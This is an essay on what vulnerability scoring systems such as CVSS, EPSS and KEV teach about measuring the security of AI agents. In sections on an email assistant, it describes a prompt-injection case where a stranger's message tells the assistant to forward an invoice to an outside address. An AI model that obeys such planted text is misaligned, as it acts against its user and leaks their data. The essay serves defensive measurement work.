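# What software vulnerability scoring teaches about measuring the security of AI agents

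## Vulnerability scores and the security figures published about AI agents

Vulnerability scoring rates software flaws so that the people who run the software can decide which to fix first. The software industry has done this for about two decades, and for most of that time it has argued about what the ratings are worth. Researchers and security companies now publish similar-looking numbers about AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. Some of these numbers count the add-ons with security problems, and others give the share of attacks that succeeded in a test.

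Counts of risky AI agent skills don't agree very well. Skills are add-ons made of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that give an agent a new ability. People download them from marketplaces, which scan them for security problems. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scans flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The three platforms host different skills, so some of the gap could reflect real differences. But on ClawHub alone, four scanners gave rates from 16.7% to 41.9%, so the rate depends at least as much on the scanner as on the skills.

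The scanners flag skills as "malicious" or "suspicious", labels that suggest the author meant harm, whereas a vulnerability usually means a flaw that an honest author left in by mistake. Published figures mix the two. An earlier analysis of 31,132 skills, cited by Holzbauer and colleagues, found a "security vulnerability" in 26.1% of them and included data theft in that category.

### What the software scores are for

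A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that somebody can use to break its security, such as a login page that accepts any password that is long enough. An exploit is what turns the weakness into a working attack, in this case the over-long password or a program that sends it. A CVE is a publicly catalogued vulnerability with its own identifier, such as CVE-2004-2761. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authorized organization, often the product's supplier, decides whether a reported problem qualifies and publishes the record. The record must name at least one product that is or might be affected, and should name the fixed versions.

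Defenders face far too many vulnerabilities to fix at once. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), counted a 263% rise in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. Its staff added details such as severity scores to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have handled priority cases first and left the rest unscheduled. To choose what to fix, defenders have four well-known tools, which serve different purposes.

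The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw, meaning how bad the technical consequences would be if somebody exploited it. Scores run from 0 to 10, and anything from 9 up is "critical". *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". It also says that when a supplier publishes no details about a flaw, NVD analysts assume the worst and enter 10.0, so that score can mean either that the flaw is severe or that the supplier hasn't published details.

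The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates, every day and for each CVE, the probability that attackers will exploit it somewhere in the next 30 days. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the fifth version in June 2026. The word "somewhere" matters because, as the security company Tenable points out, people tend to misread "exploited in the wild" as "exploited everywhere".

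The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), a list of flaws that attackers have exploited or tried to exploit. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to be listed. A failed attempt counts as exploitation, even one against a honeypot (a decoy machine). Scanning for the flaw and publishing code that demonstrates an attack don't count.

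Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree whose output is an action. In the version CISA (2022) released, the user assesses five factors: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, whether an attack can be automated, how much the organization's mission depends on the affected system, and how an attack would affect public well-being. The answers lead to one of four actions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act.

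### An email assistant reads a hostile message

Suppose a user asks an email agent to go through the morning's messages and reply to any about Thursday's meeting. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next as a loop. The model takes in the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may also look something up in a reference database or reason about a plan. Then it writes a tool call, a command such as "open the newest message", which other software executes. The text of the message comes back into the model's working memory, and the loop starts over.

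If one of the messages comes from a stranger and contains a line telling the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address, the model may take that line as an order. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's message in a single stream of text, separated only by written markers. Planting instructions in material an agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes, is called prompt injection. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to missing privilege isolation, meaning that a language model receives commands and data through the same channel, whereas an ordinary program can keep them separate.

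The assistant also needs access to the mailbox. Often this is through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The user may also have added a skill, such as one that explains how the company files its invoices. Each addition gives an attacker another way in. An MCP server can pass along hostile text, a skill can contain it in its instructions, and either can have ordinary programming bugs.

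### A count of products and a rate of attacks

Two kinds of figure dominate what people publish about the security of such systems. One is prevalence, the share of a defined population that has a defined flaw at a given time:

prevalence = products with the flaw ÷ products in the population

The other is the attack success rate, which comes from a test under stated conditions:

attack success rate = attacks that succeed ÷ attacks tried

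Prevalence and attack success rate are easy to confuse because both are percentages. If a survey of 1,000 email assistants finds 200 that will forward documents without asking their user, the prevalence is 20%. If a laboratory sends 200 hostile messages to one assistant and it obeys 40 of them, the attack success rate is 20%. A headline could call either result "20% vulnerable", even though the problem affects only a fifth of the assistants in the survey but everyone who uses the assistant the laboratory tested.

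Each figure also depends on choices that the percentage doesn't show. Prevalence depends on which products the population includes and what counts as the flaw. The success rate depends on the attacks. Of 37 papers on prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected, 14 use automated search to find wordings that work. Yet most tests of defences still rely on hand-written attacks, so a low success rate may just mean that the testers put little effort into finding effective ones.

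### The chain from flaw to harm

Neither number measures harm. Before the stranger's message costs anybody money, several things have to happen in order. The assistant must have the weakness. The attacker must be able to reach it, which here means that outsiders can write to the inbox and that the assistant can send mail unsupervised. Somebody has to actually try. The attempt has to work. And the invoice has to be worth something to the thief. As a formula, with the upright bar read as "given":

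expected loss = P(present) × P(reachable | present) × P(attacked | reachable) × P(success | attacked) × average loss after a success

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In an invented example, 20% of assistants have the weakness, half of those are reachable, and attackers try 1% of the reachable ones in a given month and succeed against 20% of those they try. Successful attacks then affect 0.02% of all assistants that month, or one in 5,000. If attackers try 50% of the reachable assistants instead, the figure rises to one in 100, even though the prevalence and the success rate are unchanged.

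The published scores and figures attach to this chain at different points.

| Score or figure | What it measures | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of products with the flaw | Present |
| EPSS | Chance of exploitation anywhere in the next 30 days | Attacked |
| KEV | Evidence that attackers have tried or succeeded | Attacked, sometimes success |
| Attack success rate | Share of test attacks that work | Success, in the test |
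| CVSS base score | Ease of attack and technical consequences, supposing somebody attacks | Success and loss, both hypothetical |
| SSVC | An action, from several answers | Attacked through to loss |

Reachability has no row of its own. It depends on the installation, so each owner has to work it out. Outsiders can sometimes see part of it. For example, Holzbauer and colleagues cite a count of 55,561 copies of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. The count comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and covers copies visible from outside, whether or not they have a flaw.

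US policy has moved towards using more of the chain. In June 2026, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (CISA, 2026) required federal agencies to prioritise patches by four factors: how exposed the machine is, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and the technical impact of a successful attack. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reported this as a turn away from CVSS scores. Severity remains one of the four factors, which seems about right because a severity score covers only the hypothetical end of the chain.

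### Where the comparison with software strains

Existing vulnerability tools work unchanged for part of any agent, because agents are software and have ordinary bugs. A flaw named ClawJacked, since repaired, let an attacker take control of OpenClaw through a local network connection. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers a batch of September additions to KEV that included LiteLLM, which routes requests to AI models. Flaws like these can get CVE identifiers and patches. The CVE rules forbid deciding whether to assign an identifier solely on the basis that the technology is AI.

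Prompt injection fits much less well. A typical CVE describes a defect that some versions of a program have and others don't, and a reliable exploit works on an affected version nearly every time. Susceptibility to prompt injection is a matter of degree. The same assistant may obey a hostile message once and ignore an identical one later, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. If a message works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty copies works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. It is correct to call that assistant vulnerable, but the label leaves out both the success rate and the number of tries.

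There is usually no patched version to wait for when an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. They also found that many defences look good on existing benchmarks because they stop the agent from using what it reads. For example, an email assistant that ignores the contents of emails is quite safe from prompt injection but can't summarise or answer them.

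The CVE rules also exclude things that figures about AI agents routinely include. General-purpose code written to do harm is not a vulnerability, though a legitimate product that an attacker has tampered with may be. A skill built from the start to steal passwords would therefore get no CVE, and ClawHub's 46.8% has no counterpart in CVE statistics. It is closer to a count of suspected malware in an app store. Getting past "inherently imperfect" detection normally doesn't qualify either. Somebody who finds a wording that gets past a prompt injection filter has probably not found a vulnerability under the rules, but the same wording would count as a successful attack in a benchmark. In doubtful cases the rules favour assigning an identifier. The exclusions could also change, because the rules require the CVE Program to consider revisions if a consensus forms around a new "vulnerability-like"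 problem.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one flaw. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE, while flaws that developers can fix independently get separate ones. Suppose a thousand email assistants run on the same model and are all vulnerable to the same attack. The closest rule covers products that inherit a weakness by relying on another product's functions. If there is no secure way to use those functions, there should be a single CVE. If there is a secure way, each product known to use them insecurely gets its own. Under this rule, the assistants would share one CVE if nobody knows how to build a safe assistant on that model, and would get one each if somebody does. A prevalence survey would count a thousand in both cases.

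## How CVSS severity scores are made and what they predict

A formula or lookup table turns multiple-choice answers about a flaw into a numerical CVSS score. The standard is owned by FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US non-profit that supports teams that respond to computer attacks, and maintained by a FIRST committee called the CVSS Special Interest Group. The newest version, 4.0, came out in 2023, but most research on how well CVSS works covers version 3.1 and earlier.

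### Eight answers and a formula

A version 3.1 base score needs eight answers. FIRST attaches a number to almost all of them:

| Metric | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
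| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Must somebody else do something first? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Can the damage spread beyond what the flawed component controls? | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (one answer each) | How much secrecy, trustworthiness or access is lost? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

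A changed scope switches the formula to different equations and raises the numbers for low and high privileges, but scope has no number of its own. Scope changes, for example, when a flaw in a website lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser.

One example is CVE-2016-1645, a flaw in Google's Chrome browser. A specially made image inside a PDF could force Chrome to write past the end of a block of memory, which let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. The attack comes over the network, works reliably and needs no account, but the victim has to open the file. Scope is unchanged, and the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. Analysts abbreviate these eight answers into a string called a vector. The vector for the Chrome flaw begins AV:N/AC:L, which stands for a network attack vector and low attack complexity.

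The formula calculates the impact and the ease of attack separately, then adds them:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

base score = 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, rounded up to 8.8

A similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat scores 7.8. The only difference is the attack vector, which FIRST counts as local because Acrobat opens a document already on the machine.

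The constants in the CVSS formula came from curve-fitting. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes the committee's process in 2014 and 2015. Members wrote vectors for a set of real flaws and sorted them by judgement into five levels of severity. They then hired mathematicians to find a formula that would reproduce the sorting. The mathematicians couldn't match it exactly, so the committee accepted scores up to half a point outside the intended band. FIRST says that correcting one misfit tends to cause others, possibly worse. Its specification doesn't explain the individual constants, or why a term in the changed-scope formula is raised to the 15th power.

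### Arithmetic on ordered categories

"Network" is worse than "local", and "high" is worse than "low", but nobody has measured by how much. Statisticians call such ranked answers ordinal. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected that the formula treats them as quantities anyway. In Mell and colleagues' summary of the critique, this amounts to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". The formula's constants also weigh unrelated things against each other, such as a step in attack complexity and a step in confidentiality, and the specification contains no evidence for the weights.

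A different choice of constants can change which flaw is rated more severe. The Chrome flaw scores 8.8, and an otherwise identical flaw that needs local access but no help from a user scores 8.4. If the constant for "local" were raised from 0.55 to 0.65 and the one for "adjacent network" from 0.62 to 0.70, the four attack vectors would stay in the same order, but the local flaw would score 8.9, more than the Chrome flaw. The definitions of "local" and "network" provide no reason to prefer either set of constants.

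Averages have the same weakness. Suppose we number the severity bands from 1 for low to 4 for critical. Product A has one low flaw and one critical flaw, for an average of 2.5. Product B has two medium flaws, for an average of 2, so A looks worse. If we numbered the bands 1, 3, 3.5 and 4 instead, they would keep their order, but B would average 3 and look worse than A, which would still average 2.5. Anyone who compares the products by their averages first needs to show how much worse a critical flaw is than a medium one.

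Mell and colleagues, who include Spring, agree that this sort of arithmetic is invalid in most cases, but argue that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws. On this view, the formula is a black box, and we should check whether it ranks flaws the way experts would.

One study compared published CVSS scores with the judgment of 12 members of the CVSS committee, using 66 vectors that together describe 90% of the flaws in NVD. Each expert compared two vectors at a time, judging which was more severe and whether by a little or a lot. A voting procedure then merged the 12 rankings into one. To fit the merged ranking, the published scores would have to change by only 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Of the 66 vectors, 65 were already in the right severity band.

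That is a good result for the formula, though a narrow one. The judges belonged to the committee whose opinion the formula is meant to copy. They compared finished vectors, so the test didn't cover reading about a flaw and choosing its vector. It also left out the other 2,430 vectors that describe any impact. The result supports using the scores to rank flaws, but it doesn't justify averaging them.

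Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the committee grouped 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets, asked experts to compare vectors that represented the sets, and used the comparisons to order the sets from least to most severe. There are so many vectors because they include optional answers about current threats and the user's own environment. The table gives a score for each set, with a small adjustment for where the vector falls within it.

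Six partial ratings decide which set a vector belongs to. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at the same Carnegie Mellon institute, defines the first. An attack rates high if it works over the network, needs no privileges and needs no action by a user. It rates low if it requires physical access or meets none of those three conditions. Everything else is medium. The Chrome and Acrobat flaws both rate medium because they need no privileges but do need a user to act. Whether the attack is network or local changes the score by a whole point in version 3.1, but it makes no difference to their rating here.

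The ranking in version 4.0 has a better basis because experts compared the sets directly. But they still only ranked the sets, so averaging version 4.0 scores is no easier to justify than averaging the old ones.

### Assessors disagree with each other and with themselves

Somebody has to choose the vector before any formula or table applies. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 active CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience using it. Each read short descriptions of four real security problems, from a pool of eight, and scored them under version 3.1.

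About 70% of those who scored the Chrome flaw said the attack came over the network, and 30% said it was local. For the Acrobat flaw, about 60% said local and 40% said network. FIRST has published an answer for both flaws, but the guidance is scattered across several documents.

Participants disagreed about whether user interaction is required for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" kind, the victim has to click a malicious link, and 76% of participants said the attack required interaction. In the "stored" kind, the code is already on the page and runs for anybody who visits, and only 58% said it required interaction. FIRST counts the stored kind as requiring interaction in its examples, because the victim has to go to the page.

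Participants agreed least about scope. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, around 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Agreement stayed below 0.08 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Version 4.0 removed the scope metric and scores harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately. The survey doesn't show whether people find that easier.

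These figures probably overstate how much people disagree about CVSS in general. The researchers chose metrics that practitioners already argued about. Participants also had less information than they would have at work, and more than half said that colleagues always or often review their scores there. But the flaws they scored were ordinary, and included the top three types on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The researchers also did not study how consistently people scored the impact metrics, because those scores depend heavily on knowing the affected system. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge impact, compared with 3 to 9 times for each of the metrics under study.

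Some disagreements between assessors change the score but not the severity band. For the stored cross-site scripting flaw, every combination of scope and user interaction gives a medium score, from 4.6 to 6.4. An assessor who also decides that the attacker needs no account can reach 7.2, which is high.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, mixed in with two they hadn't seen. Of these participants, 68% put at least one of the repeated problems in a different severity band. Of the 118 individual repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants hadn't simply become stricter or more lenient.

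The follow-up may have used hard cases. The researchers picked the two flaws partly because people had disagreed about them the first time. The other two problems were arguably not vulnerabilities at all. One was a web server that reveals its version number, and the other was a missing protection for login cookies. Leaving out those two problems hardly changes the result, because participants still moved 25 of the remaining 59 ratings to a different band.

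The version-number problem also shows how much a score can depend on one answer. NVD scores it 5.3 because it counts the leak as a small loss of confidentiality. An assessor who thinks the version number isn't confidential would record no impact, which makes the score 0. One survey participant admitted to picking "physical" as the attack vector just to get a low score. For the version-number problem, that choice would lower the score from 5.3 to 2.4.

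Wunder and colleagues found no link between how long people had used CVSS and how often they scored correctly, as judged against FIRST's published examples. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but around 30% of the sample had never read them. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in performance, which suggests that the main problem is the metrics and their documentation.

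Earlier studies compared people's answers with the official ones in NVD. Wunder and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Luca Allodi and others, with 73 participants and 30 flaws picked at random from a list of 100 that FIRST had used to develop the formula. Computer science students were less accurate than security students or security professionals, but even those two groups' scores varied widely. Accuracy rose with work experience, unlike in the later survey. Allodi and his co-authors left out scope because even CVSS's designers had trouble identifying its correct value. In a 2015 survey with 384 participants, Hannes Holm and Khalid Afridi found that 38% of assessments under version 2 fell in a different severity band from NVD's.

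These two studies measured accuracy as agreement with NVD, but when an assessor and NVD disagree, either may be wrong. NVD's analysts are assessors too, and some of Wunder's participants complained that the analysts don't follow FIRST's guidelines strictly.

### Fewer second opinions at the National Vulnerability Database

NVD's scores had the advantage of coming from one office, even if they were sometimes wrong. Until April 2026, NIST's policy was to score the severity of every submitted CVE itself, even when the submitting organization had already supplied a score. It no longer does this routinely, though users can email to request a separate score. NIST describes the second score as duplicated effort, and it had good reason to reduce its workload, because submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before.

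People in the survey often disagreed, so there is no reason to assume that the second score would have duplicated the first. The submitter is also often the company that makes the product, which may prefer its flaws to look mild. Two competing products can now each be scored by their own maker, with no common assessor.

FIRST expects a product's supplier, or somebody acting for it, to produce most base scores, because they usually have the best information about the product. Individual scores may therefore become more accurate while getting harder to compare. It will also be harder to check whether this has happened. When a flaw had two scores, researchers could compare them to see which suppliers were lenient, but NIST's decision removes many of those pairs.

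Comparisons over time also become less reliable. If average severity falls in late 2026, software may have become safer, or suppliers may be giving similar vulnerabilities lower scores than NIST's staff did. Researchers who use these scores should record who assigned each one and when.

### Whether attackers exploit the high-scoring flaws

An unreliable score can still be useful if higher scores roughly match the flaws that attackers use. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) tested this with four datasets. The largest was NVD, which then held 49,599 flaws. The second was Exploit-DB, a public archive that listed 8,122 flaws with a proof of concept, meaning code that demonstrates an attack. The third contained 114 flaws used by exploit kits on the black market. An exploit kit is a website that checks each visitor's computer for known flaws and infects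 it through any it finds. The fourth was a public list from the security company Symantec of 1,277 flaws that its products had detected in real attacks or malware. The paper treated the flaws on Symantec's list as the exploited ones.

Dividing Symantec's counts by NVD's gives the approximate share of flaws in each score range that attackers exploited:

| CVSS score | Flaws in NVD | Exploited, according to Symantec | Share exploited |
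|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to below 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

The score has some predictive value, since flaws scoring 9 or more were about seven times as likely to be on Symantec's list as those scoring below 6. But more than half of the exploited flaws scored below 9. A defender who fixed every flaw scoring 6 or more would have fixed 56% of all flaws and 79% of the exploited ones. Fewer than 4% of the flaws fixed would have been on the list.

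Raw counts like these can mislead because Symantec's products detect attacks on some kinds of software better than on others. If flaws in the software where detection is better also tend to get high scores, the scores will appear to predict attacks even if attackers ignore severity.

Researchers studying smoking and lung cancer had a similar problem, because smokers and non-smokers differ in other ways that affect their health. One solution was the case-control study, in which researchers match people who have the disease (the cases) with otherwise similar people who don't (the controls), then compare how many in each group smoked. If smoking is much more common among the cases, the traits the two groups share can't be the explanation.

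Allodi and Massacci adapted this to software. Their cases were the exploited flaws on Symantec's list, and the CVSS score took the place of smoking as the possible risk factor. They drew random samples from NVD, Exploit-DB and the exploit kits, choosing flaws so that each sample had the same mix of technical characteristics as the cases. From the samples they estimated how the chance of exploitation varied with the score, and how much risk a defender would remove by using the score to decide what to patch.

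Patching by CVSS score alone reduced the risk by only about 3%. Also considering proofs of concept or black-market exploits raised the reduction to as much as 60%, with black-market exploits adding much more than proofs of concept. Allodi and Massacci describe the extra benefit from a published proof of concept as "not large", and they compare patching the flaws that exploit kits target to wearing a seat belt.

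The simple overlaps between the lists are consistent with this. About 76% of the flaws in exploit kits also appeared on Symantec's list, compared with 4% of flaws that had only a proof of concept and 2% of the remaining flaws in NVD. Many researchers write a proof of concept to claim a reward from a company, so its existence doesn't mean that criminals are interested in the flaw. A criminal who sells an exploit kit needs the exploits to work. However, the 114 flaws in exploit kits can cover at most 9% of the 1,277 on Symantec's list, so a defender who patched only those would miss most of the flaws that attackers used.

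These findings depend on one company's sensors. Allodi and Massacci acknowledge that Symantec's data leave out attacks by determined individuals on particular companies, and may miss old or rare software. Symantec therefore probably missed attacks on some of the flaws counted as unexploited. The list also records only whether attackers used a flaw, so a flaw with one known attack counts the same as one with a million.

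The 3% may also slightly understate how useful CVSS is. Some of the characteristics used for matching, such as the effects on confidentiality and integrity, were components of the score. Flaws matched on those characteristics will tend to have similar scores, so the score is less able to distinguish them. The exploit-kit result may be overstated, because exploit kits attack ordinary people's computers, which a company like Symantec can see well.

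One finding doesn't depend on matching. Nearly every flaw in all four sets scored between 8 and 10 on the separate exploitability subscore of CVSS version 2, the version current at the time. Because the scores were so close together, the subscore couldn't separate the flaws that attackers would use from the rest. Version 3.1 uses different answers and constants, so the finding may not fully apply to it.

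### "Severity, not risk"

FIRST replies that results like these test CVSS for something it isn't meant to do. Its guide to version 4.0 has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". A base score assumes that an attacker has already found the flaw and that the consequences are the worst that could reasonably follow. It doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, so a high score isn't wrong just because nobody exploits the flaw.

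FIRST also says, in its specification for version 3.1, that users should supplement the base score with optional metrics for the current threat and their own environment. It lists further considerations that CVSS leaves out, such as financial losses, danger to life and how many customers use a product. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from FIRST, sets out steps for adding the optional metrics, which the committee "strongly recommends". Version 4.0 labels scores that lack these metrics CVSS-B, so that readers can tell they are seeing only a base score. On this account, a company that treats the base score alone as the risk to its own systems is responsible for the mistake.

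Many companies use CVSS to assess risk without its optional scores. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 56% of participants used CVSS to assess risk and 59% used it to decide what to fix first, but only 55% used the optional scores at work. Others wanted to use them but said that their employers' practices determined whether they did. NVD doesn't supply these scores, because it publishes only base metrics.

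Spring and his co-authors agree with FIRST about the misuse but disagree about whether it excuses the standard. One of the co-authors, Art Manion, thinks widespread misuse is a reason to replace CVSS, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

Individual users aren't entirely to blame for relying on CVSS scores alone, because some have been required to. According to FIRST, the payment card industry's security standard adopted CVSS in 2007 and required merchants who process cards to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher. Under that rule, only the score determined whether a flaw put a merchant out of compliance, regardless of how likely an attack was. FIRST cites the rule as an example of how widely CVSS has been adopted.

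The rule also meant that small disagreements could change whether a merchant passed. If one assessor gives the web server's version number a 5.3 and another gives it a 0, the merchant fails with the first and passes with the second. Even the half-point error that FIRST accepts in its own formula would move some flaws across the pass/fail threshold.

US government policy is a less clear example. Allodi and Massacci describe a federal purchasing notice that required security products to follow a NIST protocol. Under the protocol, organizations were to use base scores "to assist in prioritizing" repairs by relative severity. They call this a rule that high-scoring flaws must come first, but the wording is softer and arguably describes the kind of use FIRST had in mind. CISA's 2026 directive is even closer to that use, since it puts exposure and known exploitation alongside technical impact.

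The severity score also partly reflects how likely an attack is. FIRST scores network attacks higher than physical ones because more people are in a position to carry them out. That is a reason to expect more attacks, not more damage from each one. The exploitability half of the formula includes many similar considerations. Since the score contains a rough guess about likelihood, it is reasonable to check how accurate that guess is.

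A measure of pure severity should give about the same score when the same person rates the same flaw nine months later. The survey results are therefore a problem for CVSS, even if critics are wrong to judge it by how well it predicts attacks.

### Severity labels for agents

Suppose two assessors use CVSS version 3.1 to score the email assistant that obeys a stranger's message and forwards private documents. They agree that the attack comes over the network, that the stranger needs no account, and that the only harm is a high loss of confidentiality. The other three metrics, attack complexity, user interaction and scope, are harder to score.

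The user asked the assistant to go through the morning's mail, which might count as user interaction, much as visiting a web page does in stored cross-site scripting. The message works only on some attempts. FIRST reserves low complexity for attacks where the attacker "can expect repeatable success", and it isn't obvious whether one success in five qualifies. The mailbox may or may not be part of the same security scope as the assistant. An assessor could defend either answer to each of these three questions. Answering no interaction, low complexity and changed scope gives a score of 8.6, which is high, while answering the opposite on all three gives 5.3, which is medium.

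So anyone who proposes severity labels for agents should first find out whether people apply them consistently. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees* describes how the developers of SSVC, the decision tree that returns an action, approached this question. In their informal trials, people often disagreed because they had different ideas of what the situation was. For the pilot test, the developers gave everyone the same information, so that any remaining disagreement had to come from how people understood the categories.

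A test for agents could likewise have several assessors independently label a few dozen problems, including both prompt injection and ordinary bugs, from identical write-ups, and repeat some of them months later. The results should show agreement on each question separately, because an overall figure could hide a metric that works as badly as scope did. A second round, in which assessors look up the facts themselves, would show how much more they disagree under normal working conditions.

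The other test is whether the labels are related to what happens afterwards. That means collecting agent flaws that attackers have exploited, matching them with similar flaws that they apparently haven't, and checking whether the exploited ones had worse labels. The flaws should be matched on the type of product, its age and how many people use it, but not on the answers that make up the label, because that would hide the effect being tested. The record of attacks should come from more than one company. If the label is meant to describe only harm, it should be compared with the damage done in successful attacks, and it doesn't need to predict which flaws attackers choose.

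A label that passes only the first test can still help a reader sort flaws by how bad each one might be. But a survey that uses the labels as weights, counting each "high" skill as three and each "medium" skill as one, needs data on attacks or losses to show that one "high" skill is as bad as three "medium" ones.

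## How EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation

Unlike CVSS scoring, which doesn't require looking at actual attacks, EPSS relies on records of them. Its developers fit a machine-learning model to those records to forecast the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, who built the third version, describe the method most fully in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023).

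### From attack records to a forecast

The model needs examples of exploited flaws, which for version 3 came from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation. These organizations run honeypots and intrusion detection systems, which watch networks and machines for signs of known attacks. For each CVE and each day, the developers recorded a 1 if any of the four organizations reported an attempt to exploit it and a 0 if none did. An attempt counted even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the organizations saw attempts against 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of the 192,035 published by then.

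The model predicts these ones and zeros from 1,477 facts about each flaw. Most of the facts (1,096) identify the company whose product is affected. Others cover the type of flaw, phrases in its description such as "remote attacker", its age, whether anyone has published exploit code, whether common hacking tools can test for it, and how often people mentioned it on Twitter in the past 7, 30 and 90 days. The model also uses the CVSS answers, but as separate yes-or-no facts, so EPSS avoids using the arithmetic that critics of CVSS object to. The most influential fact was the number of references in the CVE record, which partly measures how much attention a flaw has received.

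EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts flaws by a series of questions, such as whether exploit code exists and whether the attack works remotely. The software builds one tree, then another to correct the first one's errors, and continues for a set number of rounds.

Jacobs and colleagues trained the final model on attacks from November 2021 to October 2022. Training on six months, two years or three years of attacks instead made little difference. They left a gap of a month, gave the model the information available on 1 December 2022, and compared its forecasts with the attacks recorded over the following 30 days. Without that separation in time, the model could have used news coverage of attacks to "predict" those same attacks.

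The facts about a vulnerability change, so the developers recalculate the scores every day, which can produce odd results. *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (Parla, 2024) describes one case under version 2, involving a notorious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. The flaw's score fell by more than 30 percentage points after someone removed its exploit from Metasploit, a popular attack toolkit, and recovered about 25 days later when the exploit returned. The flaw itself hadn't changed, and people kept publishing new variants of the exploit elsewhere throughout.

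### What calibration means here

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities predict. If EPSS is calibrated, about 100 of every 1,000 flaws that score 0.10 should have recorded attacks in the next 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues grouped the December 2022 forecasts by score, plotted the scores against the share of flaws in each group with recorded attacks, and found a close match.

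They also report a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an exploited flaw as 1 and any other as 0. Lower is better, and they call their score of 0.0162 "objectively very low". The score is less impressive than it sounds because exploitation is rare. Attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 CVEs that month, about 4.2% of the total. Someone who knew only that rate could have given every flaw a 4.2% chance and scored about 0.040. The model's score was roughly 60% lower, which is a real achievement and describes its performance more usefully than the raw score does.

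If 4.2% of flaws are exploited, scoring every flaw at 4.2% would be perfectly calibrated on average but wouldn't help anyone decide what to patch. So an evaluation has to measure both calibration and how well the scores separate exploited flaws from the others.

### Coverage, efficiency and effort

The developers of EPSS judge a patching rule by three percentages:

coverage = exploited flaws the rule selects ÷ all exploited flaws

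efficiency = exploited flaws the rule selects ÷ all flaws the rule selects

effort = all flaws the rule selects ÷ all flaws

Statisticians call coverage "recall" and efficiency "precision". "Exploited" here means that the sensors recorded an attempt in the 30 days after the score.

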